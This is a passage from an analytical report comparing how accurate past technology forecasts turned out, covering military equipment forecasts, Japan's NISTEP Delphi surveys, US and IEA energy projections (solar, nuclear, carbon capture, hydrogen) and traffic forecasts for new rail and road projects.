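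The 21% is also an average over short and long horizons, so it isn't the right benchmark for every field. The ten-year forecasts had a hit rate of 34%, nearly three times the 12% expected from guessing. Those with horizons of more than 20 years had a hit rate of 37%, only modestly better than guessing. Mullins found no significant difference in accuracy between horizons, but the shorter forecasts were much more informative.

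Part of the score for demographics comes from its long forecast horizons. For the UN's 1969 forecasts of urban and rural population in 2000, a random guess would succeed 33% of the time, and the report's actual hit rate was 43%. A better comparison would subtract from each forecast's result the chance of guessing correctly at the same horizon, and then average by field.

### Military forecasts for 2020

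Kott and Perconti tested whether the pattern Albright had found also held for weapons and military equipment. They took their 81 forecasts from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a formal report for a defence think tank, a news magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They sorted the forecasts into seven categories and compared the categories' average scores. The counts in the table come from the list of forecasts in the paper's appendix.

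| Category | Group | Forecasts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | Information | 14 | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Information | 8 | 0.94 |
| Command and control | Information | 16 | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | Physical | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | Physical | 3 | 0.67 |
| Platforms (vehicles and aircraft) | Physical | 19 | 0.66 |
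| Weapons against visible targets | Physical | 9 | 0.50 |

Every information category did better than every physical one. The 38 information forecasts averaged 0.87 and the 43 physical forecasts averaged 0.65. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a hit, 36 of the 38 information forecasts were hits (95%), compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones (70%). The probability of a gap this large by luck is 0.0044. If the score has to be *above* 0.5, the counts fall to 32 of 38 (84%) and 27 of 43 (63%), and the probability rises to 0.035. The gap is more than 20 points with either cut-off, but the evidence that it isn't luck is much weaker with the stricter one.

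The probabilities assume that the forecasts were independent, but many weren't. Although Kott and Perconti merged similar forecasts, the command and control category still has several that depend on one development, the digital network. They include forecasts that satellites, drones and ground sensors would feed a real-time picture of the whole theatre of war, that this picture would update about every 20 seconds, that commanders could see every enemy platform on a screen, and that they would stay linked to the picture while moving. Once armies had good networks, most of these were likely to come true together. The 38 information forecasts therefore provide fewer than 38 independent pieces of evidence, and the true probability of getting this result by luck is higher than 0.0044.

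Some of the physical forecasts also contradicted each other. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon predicted that no ground or air platform would have one. He also predicted that laser weapons would not be available on these platforms, but two other sources expected aircraft to carry them. At most one side of each pair can be entirely right, so these four forecasts were bound to lower the average for weapons against visible targets, a category with only nine forecasts. This doesn't explain the whole gap. If we remove both pairs and assume that one forecast in each was a hit, the physical group still scores 28 out of 39, or 72%. The information group had a contradiction too, because O'Hanlon expected networks to lack the capacity to distribute imagery on the battlefield.

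A more serious problem is that the physical forecasts were often more ambitious. The information group includes forecasts that computers would be widely used on the battlefield and multispectral sensors would be available. The physical group includes a combat vehicle that follows the terrain without touching it, and a light combat vehicle that an aircraft would carry, with its crew inside, for more than 1,500 km at up to 200 km/h. Some physical forecasts were modest, such as a laser-guided tank munition, and the network forecasts were fairly bold for the 1990s. Nobody has rated how difficult the 81 statements were when they were written, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain if both groups had been equally ambitious.

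The people who scored the forecasts may also have affected the result. Kott and Perconti used ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army, all with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience. Each worked independently, could use only published information, and scored only the statements in fields they claimed to know. Together they made 637 assessments.

These assessors were well qualified to judge whether a weapon worked, but they all had the same employer and knew which field each forecast belonged to. Kott and Perconti held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory and argue that long-term forecasts are useful for managing research. This gave them some reason to welcome a high overall score, but no obvious reason to favour sensors over vehicles. A bigger worry is that some specialists may have been stricter than others. If the sensor specialists were more generous than the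 vehicle specialists, the information group would score higher even if its forecasts were no better.

The assessors also disagreed about what some forecasts meant. Of the eight who scored the prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six gave it full marks, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it zero. For a tilt-rotor combat aircraft, six of the seven assessors gave half marks and one gave zero. A forecast with scores like these is a hit under the looser cut-off and a miss under the stricter one.

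The paper appeared in 2018, but most of the forecasts were for 2020 and a few were for 2025. The assessors therefore had to judge some physical systems early. If vehicles and weapons take longer to pass their final tests than software does, judging early would have lowered the physical group's score more. Even so, two more years would probably not have closed a gap of more than 20 points.

This is the best evidence in any of these databases that information technologies are easier to forecast. It supports the direction of Albright's result with a different period and different judges, but the size of the difference is much less certain. The evidence also comes from military equipment, and we can't learn much about railways, electric cars or airliners from forecasts about armoured vehicles.

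### The Army's STAR 21 forecasts

Another set of Army forecasts from the same decade gives a different ranking. The National Academies' *STAR 21* (1992) forecast which technologies in eight groups, from computer science to propulsion, would be available within 10 to 15 years, early enough for the Army to include them in its systems by 2020. About 15 years later, for *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) interviewed senior Army scientists and engineers about 104 topics from the forecasts. The interviewers asked which predictions were about right, too optimistic, too cautious or wrong, and what the forecasters had missed, then graded each section from A to F.

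Computer science, AI and robotics received a C, as did propulsion and power (the group closest to transport and energy) and the group covering optics, photonics and directed energy. Electronics and sensors received a B, as did biotechnology and advanced materials. The overall grade was about C. Computing therefore scored no better than engines and worse than biotechnology, the opposite of what we would expect from the results of Albright and of Kott and Perconti.

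The main reason is probably that the graders counted omissions. The computing forecasters correctly predicted that battlefields would have computer networks, and their discussion of simulation was accurate. But they missed the World Wide Web, wireless communications, search engines and the spread of personal computers, all of which changed how soldiers communicate. Kott and Perconti's scoring doesn't penalize forecasters for technologies that nobody predicted. Computing can therefore have both the highest hit rate and the most important omissions, as it did among *Technology Review*'s picks.

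Lyons and colleagues also counted excessive caution as an error, whereas Kott and Perconti's rule counts a technology that arrives early as a success. *STAR 21* underestimated the progress of distributed processing, in which many computers share a task, and how far the cost of memory chips would fall. Computing advanced fast enough to produce several errors of this kind, while errors in propulsion and weapons were more often overestimates. For example, electromagnetic guns developed more slowly than the forecasters expected.

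The grades deserve less weight than Kott and Perconti's scores. Different people graded different fields, and the number of graders ranged from two for biotechnology to seven for propulsion. One of the two graders for computing was a Dr Lyons, apparently the assessment's lead author. Most graders read only the summary volume, and some of them faulted the forecasters for omitting things that appeared elsewhere in the study. For instance, satellite navigation was missing from the computing section but appeared in a separate section on electronic systems.

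The B for biotechnology also looks generous. The graders agreed with the forecast of small, deployable units for biological production, and thought the section too cautious about medical diagnostics. But they noted that soldiers' immune systems had not been enhanced as predicted, that spider silk was not progressing, and that biocomposite armour and camouflage derived from biology had not arrived. A grader who counted hits and misses might well have given biotechnology a lower mark than computing.

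In the follow-up *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*, Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009) estimated that about a quarter of the *STAR 21* predictions were right on target. They argue that gradual change is easier to predict than revolutionary change. This fits the computing forecasts, which were right about processing speeds in the electronics section but missed the internet in both the electronics and computer science sections.

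A forecast's grade also depends on when it is checked. *STAR 21* predicted that the Army would make considerable use of neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Graders in 2008 found that these had not taken hold, at least in the Army, which was a fair assessment given the study's horizon of 10 to 15 years. Neural networks have since become the basis of most advanced AI systems, so the forecast seems to have been right about the technology but wrong about how soon it would be useful.

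## National expert surveys checked decades later

The databases in the last section mix different kinds of documents, so a difference in accuracy between two fields can come from the documents rather than the fields. National foresight surveys avoid part of this problem because their organisers ask experts in every field the same questions at the same time. Japan's government, which has the longest record, has asked experts about the next thirty years roughly every five years since 1971, and it later checks which forecasts came true.

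### How the Japanese surveys work

The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer the questions again. RAND developed the method, and its 1964 survey did badly in Mullins's database.

The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government institute, has run the Japanese surveys since the fifth, in 1992. NISTEP's *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005) describes how more than 170 specialists in thirteen committees drew up 858 topics, such as an effective technique for preventing cancer from spreading. Each committee then nominated people who knew its field well. About 2,660 of them answered the first questionnaire and about 2,240 the second. The expected date of each topic is the median answer.

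Seeing the group's answers tends to make people more cautious. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that the second round of the tenth survey pushed the expected date back by two or three years for around 20% of topics. Medical respondents seem especially prone to this. NISTEP's report on the eighth survey lists 15 topics whose expected date of general use was pushed back by five years or more, and 11 of them are medical.

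The topics are worded more uniformly than those in most collections of forecasts. Until the seventh survey, each topic specified one of four stages: scientific explanation, development, practical use or widespread use. Someone checking a forecast therefore knows whether it requires a working technique or one that most hospitals have adopted. Kahn and Wiener's list often left this unclear.

### How NISTEP judges old topics

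When NISTEP prepares a new survey, it asks expert panels to judge whether each topic in surveys from about twenty or more years earlier has been fully realised, partly realised or not realised. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) gives the results by field for the surveys of 1971 and 1977.

The panels did not check whether topics came true on time because, as Yokoo (2011) explains in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, the actual year is often hard to determine. A technology that was forecast for 1980 but arrived in 1995 therefore counts as fully realised in the 1997 report, although it would fall far outside a 30% window.

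NISTEP assessed every topic with an expected date of 1996 or earlier, plus any later topic that had already come true, so topics that weren't yet due could raise a field's score but not lower it. This matters most for space, where NISTEP assessed only 18 of the 32 topics in the 1977 survey. Seventeen of those were at least partly realised, which is 94% of the assessed topics but only 53% of all 32.

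The table shows the fields that appear in both surveys in roughly the same form. "At least partly" combines full and partial realisation.

| Field | 1971 survey: topics assessed | Fully | At least partly | 1977 survey: topics assessed | Fully | At least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 105 | 34% | 65% | 53 | 42% | 64% |
| Health and medical care | 83 | 19% | 82% | 41 | 17% | 83% |
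| Food | 96 | 29% | 77% | 69 | 26% | 72% |
| Space | 23 | 35% | 57% | 18 | 44% | 94% |
| Marine development | 25 | 24% | 64% | 28 | 21% | 71% |
| Environment | 20 | 10% | 60% | 47 | 6% | 55% |
| Education | 15 | 13% | 53% | 24 | 13% | 63% |
| Leisure | 20 | 25% | 55% | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| Transport | 20 | 10% | 25% | 20 | 5% | 40% |
| Energy | 24 | 13% | 25% | 21 | 14% | 24% |
| All fields in the survey | 588 | 26% | 64% | 549 | 21% | 63% |

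### Computing against medicine

Computing forecasts did better than medical ones only when we count full realisation alone. In the 1971 survey, 68 topics in each field were at least partly realised, but 36 information topics were fully realised, compared with 16 medical ones. In the 1977 survey, 34 topics in each field were at least partly realised, of which 22 were fully realised in information and seven in medicine. Chance alone would produce gaps this large about one time in twenty, or less, whichever way we count.

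A compromise is to give partly realised forecasts half a mark, much as Kott and Perconti's experts could score a forecast between 0 and 1. Information forecasts then score 50% for the 1971 survey and 53% for the 1977 survey, and medical forecasts score 51% and 50%, so forecasts in the two fields were about equally accurate.

Medicine's lead on the looser measure also comes partly from NISTEP's rule about which topics to include. Medicine had more topics that were not yet due, and the rule dropped those that hadn't come true. Dividing by all the topics in the survey instead cuts medicine's lead over information from 17 percentage points to five in the 1971 survey, and from 19 to two in the 1977 survey. But this unfairly counts some topics as failures before they are due. The true difference is probably somewhere in between.

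Computing wasn't clearly the best field even on full realisation. In the 1971 survey, 49% of the topics on developing new materials were fully realised and 78% at least partly. Of the information division's three parts, "information technology" had 40% fully realised and 62% at least partly. The part on social and economic uses of computers had only 20% fully realised, which agrees with Wise's finding that people predict the effects of technology less well than the technology itself.

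In the 1977 results, NISTEP lists a field called "software science", which is probably a mistranslation. Yokoo calls it "soft science", a Japanese term of the time for applying systems analysis and computing to planning and social problems. Of its 27 topics, one was fully realised and five partly. Counting the field under information anyway would lower that category's share of fully realised topics from 42% to 29%.

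### Energy and transport

Transport and energy did badly on every measure. About a quarter of the energy topics were at least partly realised in each survey, compared with nearly two-thirds of the information topics. If the two fields were equally easy to forecast, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in either survey. Energy looks even worse when all the topics are counted, because 12 of the 33 energy topics in the 1977 survey weren't due and hadn't happened. The gap is much clearer than in Mullins's database, where energy was only six points behind technology.

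The order of the fields was fairly stable between the two surveys. For the ten fields in the table, the correlation between their rankings is 0.86 for full realisation and 0.74 when partial realisation counts, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Space changed rank the most. The stability is partly artificial because the organisers carried some topics over from one survey to the next. For example, both surveys include a traffic control system for large cities, expected in 1983 in one and 1996 in the other.

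NISTEP's panels also recorded why topics had failed. Technical problems were the most common reason overall, but cost mattered much more in transport than in other fields. Large hovercraft and hydrofoils for long coastal routes were too expensive, while electric cars for city use failed for technical reasons. Many of the 1977 energy topics were about replacing oil, because experts chose them soon after the oil crisis. Those experts misjudged the price of oil more than the engineering. Prices later settled down, and technologies such as turning coal into liquid fuel were no longer worth the cost.

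Communications topics often went unrealised because something better had come along. According to Yokoo's Japanese original (2010), this accounts for about 30% of the unrealised communications topics in the fourth and fifth surveys. One was a worldwide version of ISDN, a way of sending digital data over telephone lines. Topics that described a service did better than topics that named a device. Respondents to the 1971 survey expected a worldwide system for booking travel and hotels by 1980, and people got one, although none of the respondents could have known about the web.

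### What "partly realised" covers

NISTEP counts a topic as partly realised if some of what it describes has happened, or if its wording is too loose for a clear verdict. Both situations are especially common in medicine and biology. The 1971 survey included a topic on fertilisation outside the body, growing an embryo outside the womb, "or artificial womb", with an expected date of 2001 or later. NISTEP listed it among the topics that had come early, presumably because of test-tube babies.

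The later checks are at least as lenient. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that panels at the end of 2009 judged to have arrived more than five years early. All 13 were only partly realised, and nine were in life science or medicine. One was an explanation of how individuals age and its use in anti-ageing therapy, which respondents expected in 2018. Another was AI that mimics the brain's thought processes, expected in 2017. It is hard to see what would have led a panel in 2009 to judge topics like these not realised.

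Still, the medical experts seem to have been too pessimistic about dates. Among the fourth survey's topics forecast for 2005 or later, the panels found that 30 of the 65 in life science and medicine had been at least partly realised by 2004, compared with four of the 22 in information, electronics and communications, three of the 25 in energy and none of the six in transport. Even if the panels were too generous about half of the 30 medical topics, medicine would still have the highest share. But across all fields, only three of the 64 topics that came early were fully realised, so these figures are weak evidence of when treatments reached patients.

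Life-science forecasts may also set goals that are easier to reach. Kuwahara (1993) reports in *A Consideration of Data Characteristics in the Technology Forecast* that 84% of life-science researchers forecast theoretical results and only 16% practical ones. Explaining a mechanism requires no clinical trial, approval or factory, and scientists can nearly always claim to have explained part of it. In the 1971 survey, all nine topics on explaining the phenomena of life were at least partly realised, but only one was fully realised.

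Medicine also has some of the survey's longest-running failures. Experts in the second survey expected a practical way to stop cancer cells spreading by 1993. The date moved to 1999 or later in the third survey, 2002 or later in the fourth and 2007 or later in the fifth. Experts in the ninth expected general clinical use in 2032. Each time, the forecast date was about 15 to 20 years away.

### Later surveys

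Yokoo describes a similar ranking for the first five surveys combined, based on panels' judgments for the ninth survey. Health, life science, safety and the environment had high shares of topics at least partly realised, and information and communications had a high share fully realised. Transport and energy were low on both measures. The main difference from NISTEP's 1997 results is the environment, which was below average then. It is unclear whether its later topics were easier or the judges more lenient.

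About 70% of all the topics in these five surveys were at least partly realised, but the share fully realised fell with each survey. The Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) compares the surveys about twenty years after each was made. The fully realised share was 28% for the first survey, then 21%, 20%, 16% and 10% for the next four. A rise in partly realised topics offset most of this decline.

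The institute, which works on the surveys under contract, gives two likely reasons. Later surveys had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which are hard to judge and often end up as partly realised. They also had fewer topics with short-term dates, which are easier to forecast. These made up 24% of the first survey but only 2% of the fifth. In the 1971 survey, 86% of the topics expected by 1980 were at least partly realised by 1996, compared with 35% of those expected between 1991 and 1995. Some of that difference arises because the earlier topics had more time to come true after their forecast dates.

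The Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) is a newer check of 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, with stricter standards of evidence. Staff searched press releases and news articles, sent unclear cases to outside experts, and then asked panels in each field to confirm the verdicts. Again about 70% of topics were at least partly realised, even though the sample included 147 from the fifth survey that an earlier panel had marked as failures. Three rounds of checks with different procedures have now found similar shares, so the figure is a fairly trustworthy measure of what Japanese panels will accept as realised.

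### The people who answer and judge

The surveys apply the same questions and rules to every field, but NISTEP warns in its 2005 report that each field has its own group of respondents, so comparing fields means comparing answers from different populations. NISTEP also found that specialists rated the benefits of their own field more highly than outsiders did, a pattern especially common in space, ocean and earth science. The judges may also differ in strictness, as Kott and Perconti's specialists may have, and the published shares would not show whether a medical panel rated forecasts "partly realised" more readily than an energy panel.

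The panels are also part of the programme they are assessing, which gives them a reason to be generous overall. The best remedy would be for outsiders to judge a sample of topics from every field without seeing the panels' verdicts.

A government survey can also help make its own forecasts come true. NISTEP runs the surveys to inform science policy, and it describes Japan's space programme as in effect a national project, so the government that listed the space topics was also funding many of them. In the 1971 survey, 78% of the topics that respondents rated most important were at least partly realised, compared with 32% of those rated least important. Funding may have followed the ratings, or respondents may have given high ratings to technologies that were already on their way. Replacing oil was urgent in 1977, but only five of the 21 energy topics assessed from that year's survey were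 even partly realised, so official priority was not enough on its own.

Germany and Britain have run similar surveys, as Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) mention in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology as Influenced by the Expertise*. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy found that people who rated themselves as top experts in the German survey of 1993 and the Austrian survey of 1998 tended to be too optimistic. Tichy attributes this to their involvement in the work and to underestimating how hard it is to develop a technology and get people to adopt it. The Japanese surveys may be less affected by this, because in 2004 only 14% of respondents in the average research area had a high degree of expertise in it.

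If Tichy's explanation is right, optimism should reduce accuracy most in fields where adoption is slow. Respondents to Japan's eighth survey expected the gap between technical success and general use to vary widely by field. In life science, they expected a gap of ten years or more for over 70% of topics and less than five years for none. In information and communications, they expected a gap of less than five years for nearly 20% of topics and ten years or more for only about 10%. They also tended to expect long gaps for energy topics. The shorter gaps in computing leave fewer years in which a change in prices, policy or competing products can make a forecast wrong about use when it is right about the engineering.

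## Energy and transport projections against measured outcomes

Japan's expert panels gave energy and transport forecasts some of their lowest ratings, but those ratings depended on what each panel would accept as "partly realised". Many energy and transport forecasts can be checked without a panel, because government agencies project quantities that are later measured, such as how much electricity a country will generate or how many vehicles a new road will carry in a given year. Comparing the projection with the measured result shows the size and direction of the error, which a hit rate does not.

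Agencies usually call these figures projections rather than forecasts. A projection is a model's output under certain assumptions, often including that government policy will not change. Planners have little else to go on and tend to use projections as forecasts, so it seems fair to judge them as forecasts. The assumptions still matter in explaining why a projection was wrong.

### American energy use in 2000

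Energy forecasters in the 1970s often chose 2000 as their end point because it was a round number, so there are dozens of forecasts for that year. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared them with the outcome. The United States used about 103 exajoules of energy in 2000 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Almost every forecaster had considered a figure that low implausible, though the energy analyst Amory Lovins had not.

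The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, by Dupree and West, put energy use at 201 EJ, nearly twice the outcome. They assumed that energy use would keep growing at 3.6% a year, about the rate of the previous two decades, but actual growth was a little over 1% a year. Over 28 years, that error of about 2.4 percentage points a year compounded to a factor of about two.

The forecast relied on a link between energy use and economic output that had held for decades. After the embargo, Americans started using energy more efficiently and the link broke. Dupree had lowered the forecast to 172 EJ by 1975, which was still 67% too high.

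Better price forecasts wouldn't have corrected the overestimates of energy use. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgensen assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that turned out to be about right, but their forecast of 168 EJ was still too high. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that models of this kind give the correct energy use only if the modeller enters prices several times higher than the real ones. The models had no way to represent people inventing and adopting more efficient equipment.

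In 1963 the research institute Resources for the Future projected steady growth in energy use. Its figure for 1980 was about right, but only because growth was faster than projected in the 1960s and much slower after the 1973 oil embargo, so the two errors cancelled. The study's medium projection for 2000, 141 EJ, was 37% too high. Checking the forecast only against 1980 would have made its method look more accurate than it was.

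Forecasts for electricity were also too high. In the 1960s, an analyst named Starr noticed that the share of energy used to make electricity had been growing by 2.6% a year, and extended the trend to about 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. High electricity forecasts and optimistic cost estimates for nuclear power led forecasters to greatly overestimate how many nuclear plants the country would need. Plant costs didn't fall as predicted, and by the 1980s orders for new plants had stopped.

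Accounting for a simple physical limit could improve a forecast. By the late 1970s, nearly every household in California's Sacramento Valley had air conditioning, so the state's energy commission reasoned that demand for it had little room to grow and correctly predicted that growth in electricity use would slow.

Craig and colleagues don't think long-range energy forecasts should be judged by their accuracy. A forecast of trouble can be useful and still turn out wrong, because it can persuade people to avoid the trouble. This may explain some of the errors, since interviews with policymakers suggest that a few of these studies did influence policy. It is unlikely to explain most of them, because the oil shocks would have pushed Americans towards efficiency even if nobody had read the forecasts.

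### The annual US projections since 1994

The forecasts for 2000 may show energy forecasting at its worst, since many of the forecasters had never seen an oil shock. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, provides a more typical sample. It has published projections from the same computer model since 1994 and regularly compares them with what happened. The table gives some results from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022). The average error ignores direction, so an overestimate of 10% and an underestimate of 10% count the same. The last column shows whether overestimates or underestimates were more common.

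| Quantity | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% |
| Energy used for transport | 11.6% | 79% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 32% |
| Gas-fired generation | 19.8% | 8% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
| Price of imported crude oil, after inflation | 45.6% | 33% |
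| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |
| Coal-fired generation | 48.8% | 98% |
| Net petroleum imports | 487.5% | 74% |

Total energy use is fairly easy to project because it changes slowly. Cars, appliances and factory equipment are expensive and last for years, so most of what will use energy in five years already exists. Nuclear generation is even easier to project, and projections of it are some of the best energy forecasts. The United States has built very few reactors in recent decades, so the EIA mostly had to project how much electricity the existing ones would produce. Forecasts of how many nuclear plants companies would build, however, have been some of the worst.

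The error for petroleum imports looks absurdly large because it is a percentage of a number close to zero. Net imports passed through zero when the United States became a net exporter in late 2019.

The EIA's projections for solar and coal had almost the same percentage error, but the average error in kilowatt-hours was more than 13 times as large for coal. The projections were 38 billion kilowatt-hours too low for solar and 513 billion too high for coal. A company deciding whether to build a power station would have lost far more by trusting the coal projections.

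Coal was about 49% too high and solar about 46% too low, so their signed average is an overestimate of about 1%, which on its own would make the EIA's electricity projections look excellent. The two errors are connected, because the sources have to add up to total electricity demand, and a projection with too much coal must have too little of something else. Energy's hit rate in Mullins's database, 10 out of 32, has a related weakness, because it doesn't show whether the misses were too optimistic or too cautious.

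Some of the errors come from the EIA's own rule that its main projection should assume current laws stay in place and tax credits end on schedule. Congress has extended the credits for wind and solar power several times, so the projections for both were too low. New laws have also tended to make energy use more efficient, so the projections for energy use were too high. A reader who knew the rule could have predicted the direction of these errors, though not their size.

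New technology caused other errors. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), which replaced the tables of average errors with comparisons of projected and actual paths, attributes much of the unexpected change in oil and gas to horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing. From about 2008 these methods lowered the cost of gas so quickly that production in some years exceeded even the EIA projection that assumed unusually abundant supplies. The cheap gas then displaced coal. The EIA underestimated how fast oil and gas would change even though the industry was long established.

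According to EIA, electricity prices stayed close to the projections throughout, partly because cheaper gas and renewables offset expected increases in other costs. As in the 1963 study, the overall projection was accurate although its components were not.

### Solar power

The best-known errors in energy forecasting concern solar power, and most of the criticism has gone to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The 2010 edition of its annual *World Energy Outlook* projected that the world would add less than 10 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year and reach about 85 GW in total by 2017. According to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018), the actual total was 402 GW, nearly five times as much, and the world added almost 99 GW in 2017.

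Global solar capacity reached 2,397 GW at the end of 2025, according to *Renewable energy highlights 2026* (2026) from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The world added 511 GW that year (pv magazine, *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA*, 2026), more than its total solar capacity in 2017.

For years, the IEA projected that annual solar installations would stay at about their latest level, but they kept rising. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions of these projections, each of which started from a higher figure than the last and again projected almost no growth. A forecaster who extended the growth in installations would have done much better.

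The IEA denies that these were forecasting errors, saying its scenarios were never forecasts. Its *World Energy Outlook 2020* explains that earlier editions reflected the policies governments had adopted or proposed at the time, and that stronger policies came later. Its main example is China, which sharply raised its solar targets after 2007.

This explanation is reasonable for one or two editions, but it doesn't work well for the whole series. By 2010 the IEA had already seen three years of stronger Chinese policy. More importantly, if governments keep adding support for solar power, the assumption that they will stop gets harder to defend every year. Solar panels were also getting cheaper, steadily enough for hindcasts (tests of a forecasting rule on past data) to follow the cost fairly well. Cheaper panels should have increased sales even without any change in policy.

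Forecasters who knew the solar industry well also underestimated it. In its 2020 outlook, BloombergNEF, a clean-energy research firm, projected about 1,530 GW of global solar capacity in 2025, and the outcome was more than 50% higher. By contrast, a 2017 scenario from LUT University in Finland had about 3,500 GW by 2025, well above the outcome. That scenario described what the world would need to get all its electricity from renewable sources, so it wasn't a forecast, but it shows that solar grew more slowly than some of its advocates had in mind.

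Different groups' projections may also share errors. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* points out that modellers often calibrate the scenarios used by the UN's climate panel against the IEA's. If the IEA's figure for solar is too low, agreement between the two sets of scenarios is weak evidence that either is right.

Researchers at LUT University, writing in pv magazine, examined every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 and found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate but those for solar power far too low. The global totals hide regional errors in opposite directions, however. In 2004 the IEA projected China's energy demand for 2030, and China had reached that level by 2010. Since 2002 the IEA has cut its 2030 demand projection for the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD by about a quarter.

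### Nuclear power, carbon capture and hydrogen

The 2010 outlook that underestimated solar power also projected 470 GW of nuclear capacity by the end of 2017, 33% more than the actual 353 GW that DW reports. DW's figure excludes Japanese reactors that shut down after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and had not restarted. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts them, which brings the total to about 392 GW and the error to 20%.

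The IEA's error on nuclear was probably larger than its error on solar in terms of electricity, although it is much less famous. The IEA underestimated solar capacity by 317 GW, or a factor of nearly five, and overestimated nuclear capacity by 78 to 117 GW. Because reactors run day and night, a gigawatt of nuclear capacity produces roughly five times as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of solar, so the nuclear error was equivalent to about 390 to 585 GW of solar.

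The Fukushima accident, which nobody could have known about in 2010, explains some of the error in projections made that year. But Teske, in *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000 2020*, finds the same pattern over two decades of outlooks. The IEA overestimated nuclear power, fossil fuels and carbon capture, and underestimated renewables, so a single accident can't be the main cause.

Some critics blame political pressure. DW quotes Teske as having heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in IEA scenarios was "basically dictated". This is hearsay, and several of the critics in the article campaign for renewable energy. The IEA's method alone may explain both errors. If modellers take governments' plans at face value, they will overestimate reactors, which governments often announce and then delay or cancel, and underestimate solar panels, which households and companies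 can install in months outside any national plan.

Carbon capture, which collects carbon dioxide from power stations and factories for storage underground, has fallen even further short. In a 2009 roadmap, the IEA set a target of 100 large projects by 2020, storing about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In its 2020 report on the technology, the IEA put capacity at about 40 million tonnes, or 13% of the target. The main climate scenario in the IEA's 2020 outlook included 850 million tonnes captured in 2030. Capacity in early 2025 was only around 50 million tonnes, so it would have to grow about seventeenfold in five years to reach that level.

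The roadmap and the 2030 scenario both describe what the world would need to do to meet climate goals, so the shortfalls are partly a failure of governments to act and are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than the nuclear figures. The targets are still evidence of what experts considered achievable, since the IEA wouldn't have set a target it thought impossible.

The clearest figures for hydrogen come from *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2025), which tracked 190 projects to make hydrogen with renewable electricity. Companies finished on schedule only 7% of the capacity they had announced for 2023. The final share may be higher, because late projects could still open. Announcing a plant costs little and can help a company attract subsidies and investors, so announcements are likely to be more optimistic than a neutral forecast.

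Solar panels are made by the million in factories, and anyone can buy a few. Reactors and carbon capture plants are large construction projects that take years and need government support. An average forecast error for energy would combine some of the largest underestimates on record, for solar, with some of the largest overestimates, for reactors and carbon capture.

### Rail and road traffic

Forecasting traffic on new railways and roads is a different task because the technology is old and known to work. The forecaster only has to predict how many people will use the new line or road, usually a few years ahead.

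*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) compares traffic in the first year of operation with the forecast available when the authorities decided to build, for 210 projects in 14 countries. *The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts* (Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe. *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts* (Bain, 2009) covers just over a hundred privately financed toll roads.

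| Study | Type of project | Projects | Average traffic compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | Rail | 27 | 51% below |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | Road | 183 | 9.5% above |
| Bain | Toll road | about 100 | 23% below |
| Hoque and colleagues | Road | 1,291 | 6% below |

Rail forecasts were by far the worst. They typically predicted about twice as many passengers as actually travelled, with traffic 51% below forecast, and nine out of ten were too high. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no improvement over the 30 years their sample covers.

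For ordinary roads, the average forecast error is small because overestimates on some roads cancel underestimates on others, but individual forecasts were often well off. In half of Flyvbjerg's road projects, traffic was more than 20% above or below the forecast, and in a quarter the difference was more than 40%. Hoque and colleagues found an average difference of 17%, ignoring direction.

The two road studies report errors in opposite directions mostly because they cover different periods. Hoque and colleagues found that roads opened between the 1980s and the early 2000s carried more traffic than forecast on average, and roads opened later carried less. Flyvbjerg's projects mostly belong to the earlier period. The later shortfall is partly due to the 2008 recession, since people without jobs drive less. After adjusting for unemployment, Hoque and colleagues estimate that traffic would have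 been 1% above forecast overall instead of 6% below. Road forecasts became more accurate over time.

One explanation for why rail forecasts are so much worse than road forecasts is that people who want a railway have a reason to promise high use. Railways are expensive, several cities may be competing for the same national funds, and the promoter often pays for the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined the reasons that people involved in the projects gave for the errors. Deliberately slanted forecasts were among the two most common reasons for rail, but were much less prominent for roads.

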